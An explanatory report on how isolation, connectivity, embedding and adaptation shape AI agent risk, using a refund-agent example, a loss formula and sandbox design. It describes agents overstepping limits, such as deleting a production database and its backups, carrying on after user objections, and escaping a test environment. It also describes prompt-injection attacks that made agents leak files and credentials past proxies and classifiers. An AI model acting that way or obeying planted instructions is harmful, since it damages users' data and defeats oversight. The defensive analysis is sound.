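# How isolation, connectivity and adaptation change the risk posed by AI agents

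## What do isolation, connectivity, embedding and adaptation mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and continue. Organisations already use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. The harm from an agent's failure depends partly on what the model can do and how often it makes mistakes. It also depends on the deployment, meaning the systems, permissions and working habits that an organisation puts around the model, so the same mistake can take up half a minute of a reviewer's time at one company and transfer money at another.

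Four properties of a deployment, each a matter of degree, explain much of these differences. Isolation is how well technical barriers keep an agent and everything outside its task from affecting each other. Connectivity is the number and kind of channels through which the agent exchanges data or actions with tools, people and other agents. Embedding is how much an organisation's processes rely on the agent, so that stopping it would be disruptive. Adaptation is any lasting change in the agent's behaviour after deployment, through updates to its model, memory, tools or workflow.

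### The loop and its parts

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat the loop as the defining feature of an agent in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia. A loop lets the system try something, get an error back and try something else. A program that sends one prompt to a model and prints the reply is not an agent, however good the reply. "Plan" here means only that the model produces output that people would call planning if a person had written it. It does not imply understanding or intent.

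The model only turns input into output. The harness is the software around it that runs the loop, translates the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. A harness can also pause at a checkpoint until a person approves the next action. Tools are functions the model can call, such as searching a database or sending email. Memory is text about earlier work that is stored outside the model and can be brought into the current task. Reid and colleagues call the software that supplies tools and memory the scaffold, though products such as the open-source agent OpenClaw combine it with the harness.

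Suppose a customer writes to a shop to say that a kettle arrived broken. The harness passes the message to the model, which outputs a request to look up the order. The harness runs the search and adds the order record to the model's input. The model then writes a reply, which the harness saves or sends. The model only produces text and never accesses the database directly, so the effects of its output depend on the harness and the permissions the harness has.

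Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, make the same distinction between the action a model selects and the permission the system finally exercises, for agents that operate browsers and desktops. A mistake in a chat window usually stays text, but they point out that in live software it can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer.

### Four kinds of isolation

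It helps to think of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, as at least four barriers rather than one, because an agent can have any of them without the others.

Network isolation limits which other machines the agent's software can reach, especially those on the public internet. File and credential isolation limits which files the agent can open on the machine where it runs, and which passwords and access keys it can use. An agent can easily have one without the other. For example, an agent that has no internet access but holds an administrator's key to an internal server is poorly isolated, even though it would look well isolated on a network diagram.

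Isolation from other agents is harder to check, because agents can affect each other without a direct connection. Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file system that both read and write. Among the companies they consulted in 2026, deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding, but assistants working for different employees could still affect each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

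An agent can also be isolated from its own past sessions. If it keeps memory between tasks, an error in one session can carry over into later ones, even if the agent has no network access. Starting each task with no memory prevents this.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a sandboxing protocol for testing agents. It classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code), host (whether it can break out into the underlying machine) and network. None of these covers isolation from the agent's own past. That omission is reasonable for a test that can start each run from a clean copy, but much less reasonable for an agent that works in a business for a year.

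Each kind also comes in degrees. When AISI cut an agent off from the outside network, except for the channel to its language model, the agent could still work out which organisation was running it.

### Connectivity, embedding and adaptation

Connectivity and isolation measure different things, though in practice more of one usually means less of the other. Connectivity describes an agent's channels, and isolation describes how firmly technical barriers confine what passes through and around them. An agent with twenty read-only data feeds has high connectivity but can't change anything in the systems it reads. An agent whose only channel is a command line with full rights has low connectivity by count and hardly any isolation. The kind of channel therefore matters as much as the number, including whether it carries information or actions and whether strangers can write to it.

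Unlike the other properties, embedding may not be visible in an agent's software. Suppose two companies run the same agent with the same tools and permissions. If the agent stopped, staff at the first company could take the work back within hours. The second company no longer employs the people who used to do the work, and three of its departments depend on the agent's output. Switching the agent off for a day would reveal this difference, but few managers will want to risk the disruption.

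For adaptation there is a compact formal description. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write an agent as a set of four changeable components, θ = (M, mem, T, W): the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, which is the arrangement of steps through which the work passes. Completing a task leaves a trajectory τ, the record of states and actions along the way, and some feedback r, from the surroundings or from the agent's own scoring. An update rule f then yields the next version of the agent:

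θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

A fixed agent is the special case in which θ′ always equals θ. Agents range widely from this case to those that retrain their own model, depending on which components f can alter and how often f runs. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) gives the same four components as the main directions of self-change.

The formula covers only changes that result from the agent's own work. In the wider sense, adaptation also includes a supplier replacing the model or an employee rearranging the workflow. Chen and colleagues divide an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. These wider changes belong to maintenance, the stage at which models, interfaces and tools drift after release.

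### How the properties vary independently

An isolated agent can adapt. Shao and colleagues tested Absolute-Zero, a single model that alternates between setting itself coding problems and solving them, updating its own parameters as it goes. It needs no customer, website or other agent to do this. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Absolute-Zero is strictly a self-training model and not necessarily an agent. However, they also tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts at programming tasks and uses them in later ones, which it can do without changing its model. Either system would keep adapting if an operator ran it on a closed network.

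An agent can also be connected without adapting. Reid and colleagues describe the customer-service agents that some cautious organisations were developing in mid-2026. Such an agent deals with the public all day. It follows a handbook of standard procedures, bases its answers on documents it retrieves, and refuses to answer when it finds no relevant source. If the company gives it no memory and doesn't change its model, handbook or documents, the agent stays the same however many customers it serves.

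An agent can be highly embedded whether or not it is connected or adaptive. For example, an insurer may be unable to operate without an agent that turns submitted forms into database entries, even if that agent has no internet access and no memory.

Distinguishing these properties is useful in practice because a control on one may not affect another. For example, a firewall does not slow Absolute-Zero's self-training, and freezing an agent's memory does not stop it from sending a customer's data to the wrong address.

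### How published frameworks describe a deployment

Researchers had words for parts of this already. The most useful is "affordance". Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, define a system's available affordances as the resources and opportunities in its environment for influencing the world, such as internet access. Sharkey and colleagues, who wrote from the London organisation Apollo Research, then split the idea of capability in three:

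- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances whatever.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities add what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it stands.

A model may be able to compose a valid payment instruction, but without a payment tool, paying is not among its contextual capabilities. If it can write to an employee who would give it the tool on request, paying is among its reachable capabilities. Giving a system more affordances enlarges its contextual and reachable capabilities while leaving its absolute capabilities unchanged, which is how a harmless model can become a dangerous deployment. An inventory of an agent's current channels can therefore understate what it could come to do.

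Affordances cover connectivity well, and isolating an agent largely means withholding them. Sharkey and colleagues come close to embedding with "extent of system distribution", which is how many people a system interacts with and how far it is part of other systems. But this measures reach rather than how hard the system would be to remove. A popular agent is widely distributed but not deeply embedded if all its users could drop it tomorrow. They also address change after deployment, but they treat it as part of learning rather than as a property of the deployment. They want a new audit whenever someone changes a system's retrieval database, the store of text it looks things up in, and they note that a database that grows while the system runs needs constant auditing.

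Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, propose a framework for reducing the risk that people lose control of an AI system, based on its deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the system's intended use and specific environment. An army might use one system to transliterate old documents and another to help aim its weapons. Both operate in the same environment, but only the second has a high-stakes deployment context. Affordances have the same meaning as in Sharkey and colleagues, and permissions are authorisations to use those affordances in particular ways. An agent with access to a social media site may be permitted to read posts but not publish them, and permission to publish has no effect if the agent cannot access the site. Stix and colleagues recommend granting only the affordances and permissions that the task needs, which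 for permissions is the long-standing security rule of least privilege.

Their deployment context includes the severity of a malfunction and the chance that it spreads to other systems, but no component covers the separate question of how much would be lost by stopping the agent. They address change over time only by advising reassessment at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes. That advice is weak for an agent that updates its memory after every case, because its behaviour can shift between reviews while its context, affordances and permissions stay the same.

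The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme. It defines a deployment environment as a system's use case plus the technical and institutional context in which it operates, and identifies three factors relevant to loss of control: criticality, access and permissions. Access corresponds roughly to affordances. Criticality is the importance of the systems that the AI interacts with, such as energy grids or cloud platforms. A shop's refund desk would have low criticality even if the shop depended completely on its agent, so criticality cannot replace embedding. Adaptation is not among the factors. Both schemes concern loss of control, for which access and authority are natural places to start, but analysing ordinary business failures also requires embedding and adaptation.

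*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "affordances" to mean the components and design of the agent system itself, and classes running code as a "capability". This could mislead readers who compare it with other papers on the subject.

### The refund agent

Our running example is an agent that handles refund requests for a retailer. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and the refund policy, and decides whether the retailer owes the customer money. The retailer can deploy it in four versions, each of which keeps this work and changes one main thing.

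In the drafting version, the agent writes a proposed decision and a reply. An employee reads both, corrects them if necessary, and makes the payment. The harness gives the agent one tool for looking up orders and policies and another for saving drafts, and the agent starts each case with no memory of earlier ones. It has no payment tool, so it lacks both the affordance and the permission to make payments. The agent is still not fully isolated, because anyone who can write to the retailer can put text in front of the model.

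The retailer could instead have given the agent a payment tool and a harness that waits for an employee's click before paying. The two designs would look much the same to the staff, but in this one the agent already has the affordance, and changing a single setting would let it pay on its own.

In the paying version, the agent issues refunds itself. The model and its absolute capabilities are the same, but the agent has gained one channel, which moves money, and no employee sees a decision before it takes effect. The consequences of a wrong decision therefore change even if the agent makes wrong decisions at the same rate.

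In the shared version, five business processes send their cases to the same agent for a decision: returns, late deliveries, damaged goods, warranty claims and cancelled subscriptions. This adds a few intake channels, but the larger change is in embedding. The retailer has moved staff to other work, and switching the agent off now stops all five processes.

In the memory version, the agent also keeps a record of past cases and consults it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a common mechanism in which the agent stores interactions that earned good feedback, then retrieves those most similar in meaning to each new case and uses them as a guide. Two identical messages a month apart can get different answers, although nobody has changed the model, the tools or the permissions. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a service agent's memory links refunds with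 satisfied customers, and the agent begins to offer refunds that nobody requested.

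## How does the deployment determine what one failure costs?

The four versions of the refund agent can make the same mistake equally often and still cost the retailer very different amounts. A simple model of loss makes the comparison exact. It adds up the damage on each day until someone stops the fault, and then adds the cost of repair:

L = Σ [r(t) × s × n × c × k] + R, for days t = 1 to T

- r(t) is the failure rate, the share of the agent's actions on day t that are wrong.
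- s is the share of those failures that pass review and take effect. Review here includes automatic checks and technical blocks as well as people. If nothing checks the agent's actions, s is 1.
- n is the number of actions per day in one process.
- c is the average cost of a failed action that takes effect.
- k is the number of processes that share the fault, assuming they are of equal size.
- T is the number of days until someone stops the fault.
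- R is the repair cost, which includes correcting records, restoring data and doing the agent's work some other way in the meantime.

The loss here is in dollars. *R-BED* (2026), an AI evaluation framework with a similar formula, also allows other units, such as hours of outage or people affected. Each unit then needs its own total, because hours can't be added to dollars.

### The refund agent in numbers

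For illustration, suppose the retailer receives 2,000 refund requests a day, the agent decides 0.5% of them wrongly, each wrong refund costs $80, and 14 days pass before anyone detects and stops the fault. The totals below exclude repair costs. If the agent pays refunds without anyone checking its decisions, it makes 10 wrong refunds a day, which cost $800.

| Version | Difference from the paying version | Loss over 14 days |
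|---|---|---|
| Paying | None | $800 × 14 = $11,200 |
| Drafting | A reviewer catches 80% of errors, so s = 0.2 | $160 × 14 = $2,240 |
| Shared | Five processes of equal size, so k = 5 | $4,000 × 14 = $56,000 |
| Memory | The error rate doubles to 1% in the second week | $800 × 7 + $1,600 × 7 = $16,800 |

The drafting version has the lowest cost in the table, which leaves out the reviewers' wages. At half a minute per request, reviewers spend almost 17 hours a day reading 2,000 requests. Review saves $8,960 over the fortnight, so it pays for itself only if reviewers cost less than about $38 an hour. The retailer also has to pay them in weeks when the agent has no fault.

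### Which property moves which term

Isolation mainly reduces s and c. A technical barrier stops some failed actions before they take effect and limits the damage from the others. For example, if the payment system rejects any refund larger than the original order, some errors never become payments, and the worst of the remaining errors cost less.

Connectivity mainly raises c and n. If the agent has a payment tool, a mistake that would have produced a bad draft and taken up half a minute of a reviewer's time instead loses $80. More intake channels bring more requests. Connectivity can also raise the failure rate, because strangers can write text that misleads the agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, lists access to external systems among both the factors that make a failure worse and those that make one more likely.

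Embedding raises k and R, because one fault now affects five processes and the retailer needs another way to run all five while engineers fix it. Embedding may also lengthen T, since a manager who knows how disruptive a stoppage will be has a reason to wait for more evidence before ordering one.

Adaptation can raise or lower r(t), the only term in the formula that can vary from day to day. An agent that learns from its corrections might make fewer errors in the second week. But in the table, the memory version loses 50% more than the paying version, although the two are identical for the first seven days.

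T depends on how quickly people learn of a fault and whether they can then stop it. They can't rely on the agent to report it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small open models on database tasks that contained hazards. After at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent gave no usable report of what it had done, usually because it had reached its limit of 15 turns. Noticing a fault may not be enough to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents between people and agents. In the lower-autonomy incidents where a person failed to stop the agent, the most common reason was that it carried on, or escalated, after the user had objected (25 of 42).

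### Why the terms multiply

Each term applies to what remains after the previous ones. The agent makes 10 errors in the 2,000 requests, a reviewer misses two of them, and each missed error costs $80, for a total of $160. If five such processes use the same agent and the same quality of review, the total is $800.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive the core of this product from probability theory. Let F be a failure, H a harm, S its severity and A the level of automation, from 0 to 1. If there is no loss without harm, the average loss per decision is the probability of harm times the average severity of harm. If there is also no harm without a failure, the probability of harm is the probability of a failure times the probability that a failure leads to harm. Together these give:

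E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

The three factors correspond to r, s and c. Multiplying them by the number of actions and processes, and adding up the days, gives the daily losses in the longer formula. Srivastava and Sah also show that if executing a failed output always causes harm, the middle factor is the chance that the system executes it. An organisation can measure that chance by planting errors and counting how many the system executes.

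Because the terms multiply, risks that look moderate separately can be large together. Suppose the shared version also has a memory, and its error rate doubles in the second week. Sharing alone adds $44,800 to the paying version's loss, and the doubling alone adds $5,600. Together they bring the loss to $84,000, more than the $61,600 given by adding both increases to the original loss, because the second week's extra errors occur in all five processes.

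The value of an improvement therefore depends on the rest of the deployment. Halving the error rate to 0.25% saves $1,120 in the drafting version, $5,600 in the paying version and $28,000 in the shared version. The same engineering work is worth 25 times as much in the shared version as in the drafting version. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, with a similar product, that an organisation can also cut its expected harm substantially without making the model any more reliable.

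Oversight isn't necessarily the better investment. Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations tend to spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight, but in their own main example, better testing reduces the expected loss more than stronger oversight does. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. Neither figure is reliable, because they assume the effect of each measure and get a 98% chance of failure by treating the loss on one disastrous day as an average. The case is better evidence for the importance of T. Knight lost almost $10 million a minute on average, so the size of the loss depended heavily on how long it took to stop the system.

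### What an average leaves out

The $80 in the refund example is an average, and very different sets of losses can have the same average. Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 errors cost $30 each, and that the other one repeats a whole batch of payments and costs $500,000. The average is still almost exactly $80. The paying version makes 140 errors in 14 days, so the retailer loses $4,200 in about 98.6% of 14-day periods and more than $500,000 in the rest. A manager who estimates c from past losses has probably never seen the $500,000 error and will estimate $30.

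Clustered errors also widen the range of outcomes. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding which of an agent's proposed actions to execute, relies on the fact that expected losses add up across actions even when the failures are not independent. Clustering therefore doesn't change the average loss, but it makes days with very large losses more common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence of clustering in the coding agent SWE-agent running GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Processes that share an agent can also fail together, which is called a common-cause failure, so the five losses in the shared version would tend to occur in the same fortnight.

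The terms can also depend on each other, because review tends to weaken as volume grows. IMDA warns that constant approval requests lead people to trust the system too readily and stop paying attention to alerts. If the retailer doubles its volume without hiring more reviewers, s will probably rise along with n, and the loss will more than double.

A less obvious dependence arises when the cases an agent finds hard are also hard to review. Suppose half the requests are easy, with an error rate of 0.2%, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.8%. The reviewer catches 95% of errors in easy cases and 65% in hard ones. A retailer that tests its reviewer on equal numbers of errors from easy and hard cases will measure a catch rate of 80% and expect to lose $2,240. It will lose $3,248, because most of the errors occur in hard cases, where the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

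Usage data suggest that this pattern is realistic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. A person who is involved may still miss an error, but it is hard to catch one when nobody is involved.

The formula also covers only harm from failures. An agent can cause harm with an error rate of zero, for example by correctly applying an unfair refund policy or by serving a fraudster who uses it exactly as the retailer intended customers to. For this reason, *R-BED* treats intended behaviour and misuse as separate routes to harm.

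### Severity, persistence and reversibility

Stix and colleagues rate scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing further unintended actions by the AI and halting the damaging process it has already started. In the loss formula, severity roughly corresponds to the damage per day and persistence to T.

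Neither axis measures whether the damage can be undone. Stix and colleagues explain persistence with a row of falling dominoes, where interrupting the harm means stopping the row partway, not standing the fallen dominoes back up. An event can therefore be easy to stop but impossible to reverse. If the refund agent sends a customer's home address to a stranger, the retailer can switch the agent off within a minute, but the stranger will still know the address. A small nightly overcharge, by contrast, might take weeks to trace but then be simple to refund.

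The graph of 12 scenarios by Stix and colleagues can't show such differences because it uses the same estimate of economic impact for both axes. The scenarios gave too little detail to estimate persistence separately. Stix and colleagues consider the two roughly equivalent for the very large disasters they plotted, but that is much less plausible for ordinary business failures.

An incident at the software company PocketOS in April 2026 shows why reversibility needs separate treatment. A coding agent had access to a credential with far broader rights than its task required. In about nine seconds, it deleted the company's production database and the backups stored on the same volume. The deletion finished before anyone could have intervened, so a shorter T would not have helped. The outcome depended on whether another copy existed, and the hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups.

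The formula also cannot properly account for irreversible failures. R is the cost of returning to the earlier state, and no amount of money can undo a leaked address or a missed medical diagnosis. Setting R to a very large number hides this problem, since a low enough failure rate will still make the expected loss look acceptable.

Several frameworks assess reversibility separately from the size of the loss. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) classifies actions by whether they can be undone and by how much damage they do if wrong. *CASEL* assigns each action a reversibility class and an expected loss. IMDA lists reversibility as its own factor and notes that a change becomes harder to undo once it creates obligations to others, as a signed contract does. Its guidance describes how the automation company Dayos scored each type of IT request on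 severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos lets its agent handle password resets alone but excludes it from security changes.

Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls, and Claude labeled only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending a customer an email. The sample over-represents software work, which involves many small calls. Even at that rate, the refund agent would take 16 irreversible actions a day out of its 2,000.

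Whether a mistake is reversible can depend on the deployment as much as on the action. In the main trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents worked on nine database systems in their standard configurations. They caused no permanent loss of protected data in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which by default saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. On MySQL and SQLite, they caused permanent losses in 15% of trials. The test setup exaggerates this gap, because in more than half of the trials with losses the agents destroyed only a backup copy, and the researchers had cleared a MySQL log that might have helped to restore data. When the researchers counted only original records, a measure they added after seeing the first results, loss rates ranged from 0 to 11% across the databases. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database, with loss rates from 3.0% to 16.8%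 across models.

In a separate test, Kaya and colleagues used a script rather than a model to make a fixed set of mistakes on four databases. The vendors' minimum backup arrangements reversed every loss of protected records. The mistakes could not affect those backups, whereas PocketOS had kept its backups on the volume that the agent deleted.

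## What does isolating an agent prevent, and what does it cost?

Isolation keeps an agent from reaching other files, other machines and stored passwords, just as the script could not reach the vendors' backups. It works whether the model misreads a request, a stranger tricks it or the user asks for something foolish.

Isolation does not make the agent better at its task. If the retailer puts the paying version of its refund agent in the strictest sandbox available, the agent will still issue 10 wrong refunds a day, because the sandbox has to let payments through.

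### The layers of a sandbox

The lightest layer is a set of operating-system rules about what a program may read and write. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the sandbox for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which runs on a developer's own machine. The agent can read files and write inside the project folder but has no network access by default. These rules prevent the agent from altering the rest of the machine, but they don't protect the project folder or any password in a file the agent can read. Some files in the project folder also control software outside the sandbox, so NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends that no agent be able to change its own configuration files, even with the user's approval.

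A sandbox may also cover less than its users assume. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only the shell commands the agent runs. The agent's file tools and connected tool servers run directly on the user's machine.

Programs on one machine normally share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel could let an agent bypass the rules. A virtual machine reduces this risk by giving the agent a simulated computer with its own kernel. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user shares with it. The agent can still damage or delete files in those folders, so Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletions.

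Limits on outgoing traffic prevent an agent from sending data to arbitrary addresses and make it harder for an outsider to control the machine remotely. Typically a proxy, a program that all traffic must pass through, checks each destination against an approved list. The agent can still do anything that the approved destinations allow. Cowork, for example, must contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside party reported to Anthropic that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's other files to a stranger's account on those servers. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now regards approving an address as permission to use every function there, and Cowork's proxy rejects requests to those servers that don't carry the session's own token.

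Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that file and network limits depend on each other. An agent without network limits could send out any secret key it can read, and one without file limits could change the system around it and regain network access.

The surest way to stop an agent from leaking a credential is to keep it out of the agent's reach. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds only a limited credential for a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is sending code to the permitted branch of the project, then attaches the real credential itself. The agent can't steal the real credential but can still use it through the proxy, for instance to send bad code to that branch. Hiding PocketOS's credential this way would have saved its database only if the proxy had also refused deletions.

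Operators can also discard the environment after each task. This prevents secrets and leftover code from building up and stops an instruction planted in one session from affecting the next. It can't recall an email the agent has already sent. The protection also fails if anything survives the session, and agents increasingly keep memory, instruction files and shared folders. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in any of these loads again each time the agent starts.

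### The confinement problem

Every layer leaves an opening because the agent has to deliver its work somehow. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, analysed this difficulty long before AI agents existed. In his example, a customer gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. Lampson found three kinds of channel through which it might:

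- Storage channels are files or other storage that the program can write to and an outsider can read.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. His example is the bill for the program's services, which its owner has to see.
- Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended for communication. A program can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can decode a message from the changes in speed.

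The simplest way to confine a program is total isolation, in which it calls no other program. Lampson considered this impractical, because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak data. Restricting the form of the bill for using the program reduces the leak through the bill to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes far more extensive measures.

A choice among N possible outputs carries at most log₂ N bits of information. If the refund agent can only approve, refuse or escalate, each decision carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and 2,000 decisions a day carry at most about 3,170 bits. A 16-digit card number takes about 53 bits, so the decisions could in principle reveal 59 card numbers a day to someone who saw them all, although the agent would have to stop deciding cases on their merits. If the agent writes free-text replies, a single reply could contain an unencoded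 card number.

Closing covert channels makes a system much less efficient. Lampson suggests slowing the program down or generating spurious activity, or else accepting a leak and limiting its rate. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. Lecture slides from Purdue University quote him as concluding that closing covert channels seems to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. For most business agents, the legitimate channels deserve attention first. The Cowork leak, for example, required no covert channel because the files left through an approved address.

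### People and software that act on the output

An agent with no tools or network access can still affect the world, but only through the people who read its answers. For example, it could persuade someone with access to a bank account to transfer money. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines a hypothetical superintelligent "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, and concludes that controlling even such a limited system presents considerable challenges.

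The argument also applies to ordinary software that isn't trying to manipulate anyone. The drafting version of the refund agent still costs the retailer money, because employees act on some of its wrong drafts. How much isolation protects the retailer here depends on how carefully employees read the drafts.

Software can act on an agent's output too, often with less scrutiny. Suppose the refund agent saves its drafts in a folder, and another program pays every draft marked "approved" each night. The agent can now make payments without a payment tool by marking its own drafts "approved". Under Lampson's transitivity rule, a customer who confines a program must also confine any program it calls, unless the customer trusts that other program. For an agent, the boundary has to include every service that accepts, trusts or runs its output, because the agent gains the powers of any service left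 out.

Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, reached the same conclusion in a 2026 commentary for SC Media. His company had presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes in popular coding tools. The boundary failed because restricted agents could interact with trusted software outside it. Karliner saw a related problem in the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pillar has a commercial interest in defining the boundary broadly, but NVIDIA's advice about configuration files addresses the same weakness, and the nightly payment program shows that the boundary can fail without an attacker.

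### Instructions and enforced boundaries

An operator can instruct an agent to stay inside the project folder, or can set the operating system to block any write outside it. The instruction is part of the model's input, so it only makes the model less likely to attempt such a write. The operating system acts after the model has produced its output, so the block doesn't depend on how the model interpreted its input.

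In a staged attack on Anthropic's staff in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send login credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level safeguards rely on what the user wants, and this request came from the user. Blocking the agent from reading the credentials or contacting the outside address would have prevented the leak in all 25 runs.

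Training makes models harder to mislead, but a low failure rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants text that the agent then treats as an instruction. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark, these attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

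How much a rule covers also depends on which software enforces it. The agent's application can inspect a command before running it, but NVIDIA points out that the application cannot control other programs that the command starts. Operating-system rules apply to the command and to those programs.

Some products put a second model between the agent and its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks proposed actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The agent can't override the classifier, but the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as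 consent.

Enforced boundaries can also fail if the software that enforces them has a flaw. Across Anthropic's products, the widely used isolation software held, and the failures occurred in parts the company built itself, such as Cowork's proxy.

### Lost usefulness and engineering effort

Huang and Zhou note that tighter containment reduces both what an agent can do and the damage it can cause. They recommend the tightest sandbox that still permits the task, but it is hard to know in advance what the task will need. Haugland (2026) reports in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that even basic test and build commands in the code editor Cursor often needed unexpected privileges. When the sandbox blocked a command, the agent tended to retry it repeatedly. Cursor's engineers had to change the harness to show the model which restriction had caused the failure.

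They also had to build the sandbox differently for each operating system. On macOS they rejected virtual machines because of the start-up delay and memory use. Maintenance continues after launch because, as Anthropic notes, each new capability needs its own configuration.

Strong isolation can make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also found that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets them retrieve event logs afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring. A sandbox that reduces c, the cost of each failure in the loss formula, could therefore also increase T, the time until someone stops the fault.

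### Approval requests

Isolation also saves effort, because an agent inside a sandbox doesn't have to ask permission for each step. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. At Cursor, Haugland found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The figures measure different things in different products, so they can't be used to compare the sandboxes.

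Automated review reduces interruptions further. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a separate agent decides whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI, sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode. The reviewing agent approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

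Human reviewers also approve nearly all permission prompts, 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they give individual permission prompts less thought than plans.

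Anthropic also reports a more direct test, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with its classifier. Even so, 13.6% is far below the 80% catch rate assumed for the refund agent's reviewers. Checking refunds is a different job, but if reviewers caught only 13.6% of bad refunds, the drafting version of the agent would lose $9,677 in a fortnight instead of $2,240.

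The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught six of the 116 it allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands the classifier missed may also have been harder for people to judge. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

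A sandbox might keep users as attentive as they are early in a session by reducing the number of prompts, but even early in a session the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Most of a sandbox's safety benefit must therefore come from the actions it blocks, rather than from better attention to the requests that remain.

### Pressure for exceptions

Users who find a restriction annoying often look for a way around it. In the Cursor forum thread *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, JenC wanted to bypass the sandbox because "so many things fail there which wastes time". Anthropic's usage data show similar behaviour on a large scale. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Most of these rules are so broad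 that they permit almost any command.

Products differ in how long an exception lasts. OpenAI lets Codex users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. NVIDIA considers it inadequate for one approval to cover many later actions, and recommends asking the user every time an agent needs to cross the boundary. That would produce more prompts, and the tester study suggests people would read them less carefully. NVIDIA also recommends a company-wide list of critical files that the agent can never access, even with a user's approval. This protection doesn't depend on how carefully users read prompts.

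## What happened in 2026 when agents reached systems they were not meant to use?

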